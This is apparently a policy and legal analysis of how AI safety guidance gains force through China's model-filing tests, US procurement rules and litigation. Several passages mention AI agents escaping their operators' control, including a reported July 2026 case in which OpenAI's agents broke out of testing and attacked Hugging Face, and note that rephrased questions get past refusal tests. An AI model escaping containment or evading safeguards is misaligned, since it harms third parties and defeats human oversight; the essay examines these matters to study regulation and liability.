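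There is good evidence that it has. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, reports that provincial offices of the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), often demand higher scores than the published ones. It therefore advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, although the figure in the standard is 2,000. In TC260-003, even the 2,000 was only a recommendation (a "should"), and failing to meet a recommendation did not count against a company's overall result.

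### The tests

Both texts list 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A training item or an answer passes if it contains none of the risks that apply to it.

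| What the company checks | Amount | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the total | At least 98% pass |
| Answers to general test questions | At least 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
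| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, which it should update every week. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, it must sample the contents, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy".

The last test in the table is sensible because, without it, a company could pass the refusal test with a model that refused to discuss anything to do with China. The questions a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

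The national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), kept nearly all these numbers unchanged from TC260-003, but its main requirements include only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers. The other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", so they are formally weaker than before, though a provincial official can still ask for them.

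### What an applicant submits

A company that has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public applies to the provincial office, which passes the filing to the national regulator, according to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration*. If the filing succeeds, the service gets a number and is added to a public list.

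Bit Wise lists the documents applicants must submit as the rules for staff who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the set of test questions. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, adds an application form, the applicant's assessment of its own security and the user agreement.

The self-assessment takes the most work. The start-up checks 4,000 training items by hand and finds 150 bad ones, so 96.25% pass. Its software finds problems in 1% of a larger sample. The model gives acceptable answers to 920 of 1,000 general questions. It refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse (95.7%) and wrongly refuses 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%). These results meet all of the standard's published numerical thresholds.

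TC260-003 also required the assessment to reach a finding on each provision, with evidence. A company that used a different method could explain why that method was equally safe. An in-house report had to be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. The national standard contains neither the signature rule nor the express allowance for other methods.

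CAC officials can then test the model themselves. Suppose the provincial office wants a refusal rate of 97%, the figure that NetEase recommends developers show. The start-up's model needs to refuse 291 of 300 questions but refuses 287. The start-up could reply that the national standard's threshold is only 95%, but it still couldn't launch, so it would probably retrain the model.

Aiming for the higher target also makes a model less likely to fail by chance. A model whose true refusal rate is exactly 95% would score below 95% on 300 random questions more than 40% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time for a model whose true rate is 97%. The Network recommends reporting this uncertainty, but the standard doesn't require companies to do so.

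A company whose product directly calls someone else's filed model, for instance through a programming interface, registers with the local office instead of making a full national filing. TC260-003 had barred providers from basing services on unfiled third-party models, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models such as Llama. The national standard dropped that clause, but the simpler registration still gives companies a reason to choose a filed model.

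### Who passes, and what happens to the rest

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The number of filed services was 64 by December 2023 and 302 by December 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Foreign companies also go through the process. Apple Intelligence had completed filing for Apple's tablets and laptops, according to a headline on Yicai's report of the latest count (2026).

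These figures show that the CAC lets many services through, but not how many applicants gave up or changed their models first, which would be a better measure of the standard's force.

The interim measures set no fines of their own. They refer to penalties in other laws and, where those laws set none, allow warnings and correction orders, followed by suspension of the service in serious cases. For most companies, delay is probably the more immediate threat, and app stores can add to it. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements*, report that one leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 because they lacked Chinese permits. The store acted under older rules, two weeks before the interim measures took effect.

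The CAC also polices services already on the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026), though not necessarily all for failure to file.

### Fast, but hard to challenge

TC260 finished its technical document six and a half months after the measures took effect. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports in *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* that TC260 chose this format over a standard because companies urgently needed to know how to comply. The national standard was issued fourteen months later and took effect six months after that. By then, companies had been using most of its numbers for well over a year.

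The committee saved time partly by skipping the open call for drafters that a standard requires. It published a draft for feedback and held closed briefings where Chinese and foreign companies could question the drafters. SESEC reports that a few foreign companies objected, but the drafters took no formal comments at the briefings and asked for them by email instead. No European company was among the main drafters.

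TC260 invited companies to help draft the national standard, but all the organisations it lists as drafters are Chinese, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a NetEase subsidiary. Developers know a lot about testing models, which is a good reason to include them, but these companies helped write requirements that they and their smaller competitors have to meet.

The limited means of appeal are a bigger weakness. The interim measures let users complain about a service but give providers no procedure for contesting a refused filing. A provider could try to sue under China's general law on administrative litigation, but an office that keeps asking for corrections may never issue a formal refusal to challenge in court. The Chengdu start-up's case is especially awkward because the 97% target that stopped it isn't in the standard. An American company facing an unpublished target could at least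 cite *Appalachian Power*.

Companies may also meet the filing requirements only on paper. They nearly always run the required tests themselves, and an anonymous Beijing technology worker quoted by Bit Wise argues that some could hide non-compliant training data. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the national standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The CAC's own tests of finished models help detect bad answers but are a poor way to trace where the training data came from.

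### Why the tests would not suit dangerous capabilities

Most of the Chinese tests concern what a model says, especially about politics. The keyword list and the refusal questions need to cover only the categories on socialist values and discrimination. The question-bank tests also don't require red-teaming, as Bit Wise points out, so a model can pass them and still answer a forbidden question when a user rephrases it.

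The 90% pass mark would be a particularly bad model for frontier safety. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on privacy, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten. A chatbot could get all ten wrong and still pass. That may be tolerable for privacy, but it would not be if the ten questions were about making a pathogen more contagious, because an average over 31 risks would hide those failures.

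This route also depends on a government approval requirement. Neither Britain nor the United States has one for AI models, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing in the United States. The nearest equivalent is the FRONTIER Act's plan to license verifiers.

Even China's filing requirement applies too late to address some frontier risks. A developer doesn't have to file a model that only its own staff use, but an agent could break out of the company's test environment and do serious damage before the company releases anything to the public.

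### Has frontier-risk guidance taken the same path?

TC260-003 lost its only direct reference to extreme risks when it became a national standard. The original document asked providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It included no tests for any of these risks. The May 2024 draft of the national standard omitted the passage, and the final version did not restore it.

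TC260 has continued that work in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee led the drafting of the first version, which the CAC released in September 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The upgraded version, from September 2025, covers loss of human control over AI. The same committee and regulator are behind it, so it could plausibly follow TC260-003 into the filing process. But there is no clear sign that officials use it to judge filings, and someone would first have to write the tests, because it describes risks and countermeasures without setting pass marks.

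The CAC has shown it can quickly add new kinds of service to the filing system. The national standard includes rules for models that run on a user's own device, which TC260-003 lacked, and the CAC now counts such services on phones separately. Interim measures on human-like companion services took effect in July 2026, and one of these services was among the 133 that completed filing in September and October. The CAC could probably start asking developers of public chatbots for evidence about bioweapons or loss of control well before China passes the general AI law that its planning agency wants to speed up.

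## Government purchasing rules

The United States has no filing system like China's for AI models, but federal agencies buy a lot of software and can refuse to buy from companies that reject their terms. In the past decade the government has made two sets of voluntary NIST security guidance compulsory, one for its own agencies and one for defence contractors.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a framework that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, could use to manage cyber risks. NIST published it a year later. It sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Congress confirmed NIST's role in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 but kept the framework voluntary.

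The first step towards making the framework compulsory was administrative. Every federal agency already had a chief information officer responsible for security and an inspector general who audited it each year. In 2016, as Liu recounts, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit questions under the framework's five functions. The change required no new law or staff, and it gave agencies a good reason to organise their security in NIST's terms a year before they were told to.

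In May 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required each agency head to use the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework "or any successor document", a dynamic reference that also covers later versions. An Office of Management and Budget memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were managing their risks and implementing the framework. According to Liu, an agency that did badly risked having its technology budget questioned or cut.

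Private firms can still ignore the framework. Liu argues that many adopted it because federal audits and budgets were based on it, but this is probably overstated. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of American organisations were already using the framework in 2015, before the audits changed, and state laws such as Ohio's safe harbour later gave firms another reason to adopt it. Liu also argues that purchasing rules made contractors follow the framework, but the main clause on protecting sensitive information in defence contracts cites a different NIST document.

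### SP 800-171 and defence contractors

That document is Special Publication 800-171, which NIST first published in 2015. It covers sensitive but unclassified government information, such as engineering drawings, stored on a company's own computers. The second revision contains 110 security requirements, most of them one sentence long, and a companion guide explains how to check each one. NIST wrote the requirements for agencies to put into contracts, so they could be used as written, unlike the device code, which British officials had to rewrite first.

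The Pentagon's contract clause gave companies until the end of 2017 to comply and required them to pass the duty on to subcontractors that handled the same kind of information. A machine shop that makes one bracket for a fighter aircraft could therefore have to meet all 110 requirements, even if it never deals with the Pentagon directly.

The clause used a dynamic reference to whichever version was in force when the Pentagon invited bids. This caused trouble in May 2024, when NIST was about to publish a third revision that reorganised the requirements and reduced their number to 97. Companies had spent years preparing for the second revision, and the Pentagon had based its planned inspections on it. Days before the new text came out, the Pentagon fixed the reference at revision 2 by issuing a class deviation, a standing departure from its usual purchasing rules. A purchasing department can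 make such a change quickly, while the Texas legislature might need two years to make a similar change to its AI law.

For a long time the Pentagon mostly trusted contractors when they said they met its security requirements. From late 2020 many had to score themselves and enter the result in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how serious the gap is. A company with no multi-factor authentication, for example, loses five points. One that meets none of the requirements scores −203.

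Few companies seem to have come close to 110. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence contractors by Merrill Research, 87% scored below 70. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, paid for the survey and had an interest in a bad result. But the Pentagon's inspector general had also found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently use strong passwords or multi-factor authentication. So almost five years after the deadline, contractors were at best partly complying with a requirement in thousands of signed contracts.

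The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which makes a current assessment a condition of winning a contract. The Pentagon began adding it to contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mostly with self-assessments. The second phase, scheduled to start a year later, requires many contractors that handle sensitive information to get a certificate from an outside assessor. A company can win a contract with 88 points if its remaining gaps are minor, but it must then close them within 180 days.

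Routine outside checks began more than a decade after NIST's first edition. Building the checks and arguing about their cost took up most of that time, since the contract clause was in place within months.

### What a false score can cost

A contractor that breaks a security clause can lose the contract. If it lied about complying, it may also owe a large sum under the False Claims Act, which penalizes fraud against the government.

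The government must show that the company knowingly made a false claim for payment or a false statement in support of one. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth count as knowledge, but an honest mistake does not. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. A company that loses owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

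MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct its score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, and the whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000.

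The company got into trouble because it had entered a precise but incorrect number in a government database. Neither NIST nor the Pentagon had to prove that a hacker had stolen anything. The same could happen to an AI developer if a contract required it to follow an institute's testing advice. Suppose an agency pays $500,000 a month for a language model, and the contract requires the developer to take its final test score from questions it has not used for tuning, as the Network recommends. The engineers tune the prompts on those questions anyway, and the executive who certifies the score knows it. After twelve invoices, a court finds that the model was worth $2 million less than the agency paid. The developer would owe $6 million, plus between about $170,000 and $350,000 in penalties.

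Vague promises are much safer for the contractor. If the contract required only "appropriate" testing, the government would struggle to show that the executive's statement was false.

Weak enforcement can also undermine these cases. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim despite knowing that the company broke a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A defence contractor could point out that the Pentagon kept paying an industry in which low scores were normal. This argument works less well for a company that reported a score of 104, because the Pentagon didn't know its true score. Still, an agency that writes AI testing rules into its contracts but never asks for the results would make its own future lawsuits harder to win.

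### CAISSI's agreement with the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government can use. It also runs USAi, a platform that, according to GSA, lets federal employees try out AI models before their agencies decide what to buy.

On 18 March 2026, CAISI announced an agreement to help GSA evaluate the models on USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for testing models before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA adds that the institute will help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and the two will write checklists for other agencies.

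Neither announcement mentions any duty for the companies that sell the models. The guidance is for the buyers, much as the 2016 audit questions were for inspectors general, but it can still affect sales. If the institute's checklist leads an agency to test models on its own paperwork instead of relying on developers' published scores, a developer whose model does badly may lose the order. The developer would then have a commercial reason to improve the model, though no legal duty to do so.

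The checklist would become binding if a contracting officer copied it into an invitation to bid, though the agreement does not require officials to do so. Because one official could do this without legislation, it is probably the shortest way for a CAISSI text to become an enforceable obligation in the American system.

In May 2025, Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI, with checklists for ministries. Japan's AI institute had published a guide to evaluating AI safety eight months earlier. That guide was an obvious source for the checklists, but the overlap in subject doesn't show that ministries now apply the institute's tests to suppliers.

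### GSA's contract clause

GSA has also written an AI clause for its own contracts. The clause went through two public drafts in 2026 before the final version, and its use of NIST's work changed each time.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI systems in general | Language models that process government data | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
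| Use of NIST texts | Documentation consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework | Four supply-chain roles based on the framework's appendix | Role definitions removed; "open" components defined partly through SP 800-53, revision 5 |
| Political content | Detailed "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept, with more technical detail | List of principles cut; "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

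GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came closest to making NIST's AI advice a contract term. On request, a contractor would have had to provide system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", such as the summary, or system card, that developers often publish with a new model. But GSA asked only for existing commercial documentation, so most large developers could have sent what they already had.

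In June GSA used the framework more as a source of definitions. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) explains that GSA took the framework's categories of people who work on AI and built four roles from them, each with its own duties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the four as the developer of the model, the company that hosts it, the company that adapts it for a particular use and the company that delivers the finished product. NIST had written its categories to help organisations work out who should manage which risk, but the June draft would have used them to determine each company's obligations to the government.

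GSA dropped the four definitions from the final clause. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors must instead pass the clause on to subcontractors that do AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring on government data. Those are also the names of four categories in the framework's appendix, so the clause still uses some of NIST's vocabulary, but neither that vocabulary nor the SP 800-53 definition includes a method for testing a model.

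The final clause does contain some of GSA's own safety requirements. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of the model at any time. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay removal costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

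CAISSI's methods are more likely to affect the government's tests than the contractor's duties. If agencies built their tests on the USAi guidelines, a model that failed could lose its place even if the contract never mentioned CAISSI. The contractor might have trouble finding out why, because GSA reserved the right in both drafts to keep its benchmarks, data and methods secret. A Chinese start-up that fails to reach an unpublished refusal target has much the same problem, although the June draft would at least have required the government to explain its basis for terminating a contract.

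Most reactions to the final clause expressed relief. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University welcomes the removal of most references to unbiased AI principles, which she considers technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods related to those principles on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that nobody can be sure what "ideological content" means. Her point is a good one and applies to safety as well. A buyer that writes its own undefined terms can change what they require after every election, while a published test method from an institute would at least give companies a stable text to work from.

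GSA could move quickly because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts government contracts from its notice-and-comment procedure. A separate purchasing law normally requires public comment, and GSA took two rounds of comments. GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would issue a formal rule or a deviation. GSA then issued the final clause as a class deviation, the instrument the Pentagon had used for SP 800-171. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The clause will remain in effect until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

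### The defence act and the White House memos

Congress took a more direct approach for the military in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering dangers such as poisoned training data, tampering and model theft. The Pentagon is to write the framework into its purchasing rules as an extension of schemes like CMMC. Until it does, the section binds only the Pentagon, not its suppliers.

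Congress pointed the Pentagon to NIST's SP 800 series as a source, not to CAISI's work. Despite its similar name, the draft on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, isn't part of that series, which covers computer security. The series includes one text specifically for developers of advanced models, SP 800-218A from July 2024, on secure software development. SP 800-218A is therefore a better candidate for a Pentagon contract clause than anything CAISI has published on measuring what models can do.

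The White House budget office has issued three main memos under the current administration on how agencies use and buy AI. One April 2025 memo requires agencies to test and assess AI before using it for high-impact purposes. Another from the same month covers purchasing, including limits on vendors' use of government data. The third, from December 2025, carries out a July 2025 executive order against "ideological biases" in the models the government buys. Crowell & Moring says this memo imposes transparency, documentation and disclosure obligations on contractors. None of the three appears to make a NIST or CAISI test method a condition of sale.

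The government can use its purchasing rules to make an institute's testing advice binding on suppliers, but it has mostly used them to address data protection, foreign control and political neutrality.

### Does purchasing reach frontier developers?

The federal government is a major buyer of AI, as Liu points out, but it is a small customer for the companies that matter most here. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year. By February 2026 the company's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, of which the contract would be at most about 0.7%. This leaves out civilian agencies and sales through other companies, such as cloud providers, so the full public share was higher, but it was still far below the share at a typical defence supplier,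 which may have no other customer.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their products for $1 for the first year, so they evidently wanted something other than the money. Liu suggests they wanted a better reputation, since other buyers treat federal adoption as a recommendation, and that seems right. Contractors may also comply with requests that aren't in their contracts. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) warns that companies with federal business may feel obliged to join the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

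GSA's clause also doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only on its own systems, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A developer could therefore sell the government an older model under the clause while its own staff used a far more capable one that no agency had bought or tested.

Purchasing rules can cover more than the products the government buys. SP 800-171 applies to contractors' internal networks, because that is where they keep the government's information. An agency could likewise refuse to buy from any developer that didn't let CAISSI test its strongest internal models. CAISSI already tests some of these models under voluntary agreements. By the time it announced new agreements in 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. However, a developer that earns 1% or 2% of its revenue from the government might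 prefer to stop selling to it rather than accept mandatory testing.

Purchasing rules work better on companies that sell the government products built on another company's model. A consultancy that builds chatbots for federal agencies this way can't easily give up its government contracts, so it would follow almost any testing document they named. But because it didn't train the model, it can't fix many of the problems a test finds.

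### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can also use its leverage to weaken safeguards. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to give in, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and GSA removed it from USAi. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which also put pressure on other defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

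GSA published its first draft clause shortly after this break, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes, and the draft favoured the Pentagon's position. It gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred those systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The vendor would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, so a refusal that the developer had trained into the model could probably have stayed. A separate filter that blocked questions on topics such as growing dangerous viruses would have been harder to defend if no law required it.

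In June, GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in the contract but kept the ban on refusals, Letson and colleagues report. Under the final clause, the government's terms override any conflicting contractor policy or terms of service, according to Wiley. But the same clause requires the contractor to report weaker guardrails within a week. The government wants guardrails that protect it from a bad product, but it doesn't want the developer to decide which lawful uses are too dangerous.

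There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's position. Elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to defend a country, and an army can't rely on a tool whose maker might restrict it during an operation. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from another supplier. The designation went further by threatening Anthropic's business with other companies. A developer that saw this happen would hesitate to adopt a safeguard the military might dislike, even if an AI institute had recommended it.

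In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

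## Lawsuits and the standard of reasonable care

A developer that turns down every government contract can still be sued by someone its model has injured. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the plaintiff to prove four things. The first is that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Companies normally owe this duty to people their products could foreseeably hurt, although in many states plaintiffs who have lost only money must usually rely on a contract instead. The second is that the defendant breached the duty by falling short of the standard of care. The third is that the breach caused the harm, which would probably not have happened otherwise. The fourth is that the harm was real, such as an injury or a wrecked computer network.

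Guidance from AI institutes matters mostly at the second step, because few jurors know what a careful AI developer does.

### Custom and advice as evidence

In March 1928 a gale off the New Jersey coast sank two coal barges under tow. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed storm warnings that would have sent them into harbour. No statute required radios, and almost no tug companies supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

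The same reasoning would apply if no AI developer checked its automated graders against human ones. That common practice would be some evidence that the check was unnecessary, but the Network's recommendation would be evidence that the check was known and worth doing. A jury could agree with the Network and find the whole industry's practice unreasonable.

American courts often let juries see such advice even when it is voluntary. Fryc quotes *Cook v. Royal Caribbean* (2012), in which a federal court in Florida held that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care". Fryc also cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), in which a girl had broken her leg on a school climbing bar. The trial judge excluded the Consumer Product Safety Commission's voluntary playground guidelines, which the school district had never adopted.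 A South Carolina appeals court disagreed and ordered a new trial. So developers can't count on keeping the Network's advice out of court just because they never agreed to follow it.

These two negligence cases are much older than NIST's 2023 AI framework, so they don't support Fryc's further claim that courts already use it to define reasonable care. They are good grounds for predicting how courts will treat the framework, but no AI verdict seems to have tested that prediction yet.

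### Broken statutes and defective products

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish that a defendant failed to use reasonable care. The doctrine applies only if the plaintiff is one of the people the legislature meant to protect and the harm is the kind it meant to prevent. Some courts then treat the failure as proved, while others presume it unless the defendant has a good excuse. Guidance can't have this effect until a statute or regulation adopts it.

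In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She based her negligence per se claim on Florida law against the sexual exploitation of children online, not on technical guidance. She also alleged ordinary negligence and a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims that treated the app's design as a product. That ruling didn't depend on anything NIST or an AI institute had written. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company would have done.

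In a product-defect claim, the plaintiff generally doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the design was unreasonably dangerous or the warnings inadequate. Plaintiffs often plead both this theory, called strict liability, and negligence. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed over the death of their son, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both theories.

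Most states let a manufacturer show that it followed industry standards, but a few don't. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2021), a Pennsylvania court upheld a ruling that barred a scaffold maker from telling the jury that its product met such standards.

Following a standard may not prevent punitive damages either. *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008) concerned a baby who died when a minivan's front seat collapsed backwards onto him in a crash. The seat met the federal safety standard, but the company had known of the danger and not warned customers. The Tennessee Supreme Court upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages.

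In the current chatbot suits, plaintiffs tend to compare OpenAI's conduct with what its competitors do and what its own staff advised. According to McGuireWoods (2025), one set of plaintiffs pointed to effective guardrails already in use elsewhere. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. A jury can understand that allegation without reading an institute's testing guidance.

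### A skipped check

Suppose a company in Phoenix sells a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. In September 2026 the company tests the chatbot on thousands of questions and has a second language model grade the answers. Nobody compares a sample of the grades with a doctor's, although the Network had recommended human checks of this kind in July. The grader approves answers that tell people with an unusual pattern of heart attack symptoms to rest at home. A woman follows that advice and suffers lasting heart damage.

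To prove breach, her expert witness would show the jury the July document and estimate that a doctor could have graded 200 answers in a couple of days. The company would reply that the document was two months old and that the Network wrote it for outside evaluators, not for companies testing their own products. NIST wrote AI 800-2 with developers in mind, but it was a first draft, and NIST was still asking which of the draft's practices were established. The company could also hire an expert to testify that specialists disagree about how much human checking is worthwhile.

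These arguments are reasonable but fairly weak for this check. Comparing an automated grader with a person takes little effort, and a careful tester would probably have thought of it without the Network's help. A grader's mistakes are also just as dangerous whether the developer or an outsider runs it. The company would have a stronger defense if the plaintiff relied on an expensive or experimental technique, or if the company had finished its tests in May, before the Network published anything.

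She would find it harder to prove causation. If 1% of all the answers were dangerous, a random sample of 200 would have had about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of including at least one. If only 0.2% were dangerous, the chance would have been about 33%. A plaintiff normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so the same omission could cost the company millions in the first case and nothing in the second. The company might also argue that 50 answers would have been a reasonable sample, which would reduce the chance in the first case from 87% to about 40%.

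Even if the sample would have included a dangerous answer, she must show that the doctor would have noticed it, that the company would have fixed the chatbot, and that better advice would have got her to hospital in time. Causation is a more general problem when agents escape their operators' control, because if every recommended precaution would have failed, the lack of one didn't cause the harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

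### Saying that you follow guidance

A company that publicly claims to follow guidance faces a separate legal risk if that claim is misleading. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. The government has to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured or that the guidance was any good.

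NIST's work has already figured in such a case. Henry Schein Practice Solutions sold software to dentists and advertised that it encrypted patient data. The FTC alleged that the company knew the software used a weaker method than the encryption standard NIST recommends. Schein settled in 2016 for $250,000. It couldn't describe weak protection as industry-standard encryption, even though dentists could lawfully have bought weakly protected software.

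If the Phoenix company had advertised that doctors checked its automated grades "as the Network recommends", Arizona could have sued it before the chatbot hurt anyone. A vaguer promise, such as "informed by international best practice", would be safer for the company, as it is in government contracts.

California's SB 53 applies the same principle to safety frameworks by prohibiting large developers from making misleading statements about their compliance (Fortune, 2026). In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

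State attorneys general have relied mainly on deception claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June under its deceptive practices law, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the primary charge in the October suits as unfounded claims of safety. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

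### California v. OpenAI

California sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (interference with rights that a whole community shares), and doesn't plead negligence.

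California holds OpenAI to its own promises. The company had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but according to the complaint it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that one alleged failure was the lack of the continuous monitoring described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its document on managing severe risks. The complaint's introduction doesn't cite NIST, CAISI or any other institute, and neither does the detailed case summary in *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026).

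*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who responded that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, *The T.J. Hooper* would counter that defence. The defence is no better against a deception claim, because a company can mislead people about its own problem even if its competitors have the same one.

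California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted many thousands of separate communications.

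The court could still consider institute guidance. Vinyas reports that California also considers it unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. To apply that test, a judge must decide which safeguards are adequate. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would be an obvious guide, but the agencies published them in October, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI should have done in July.

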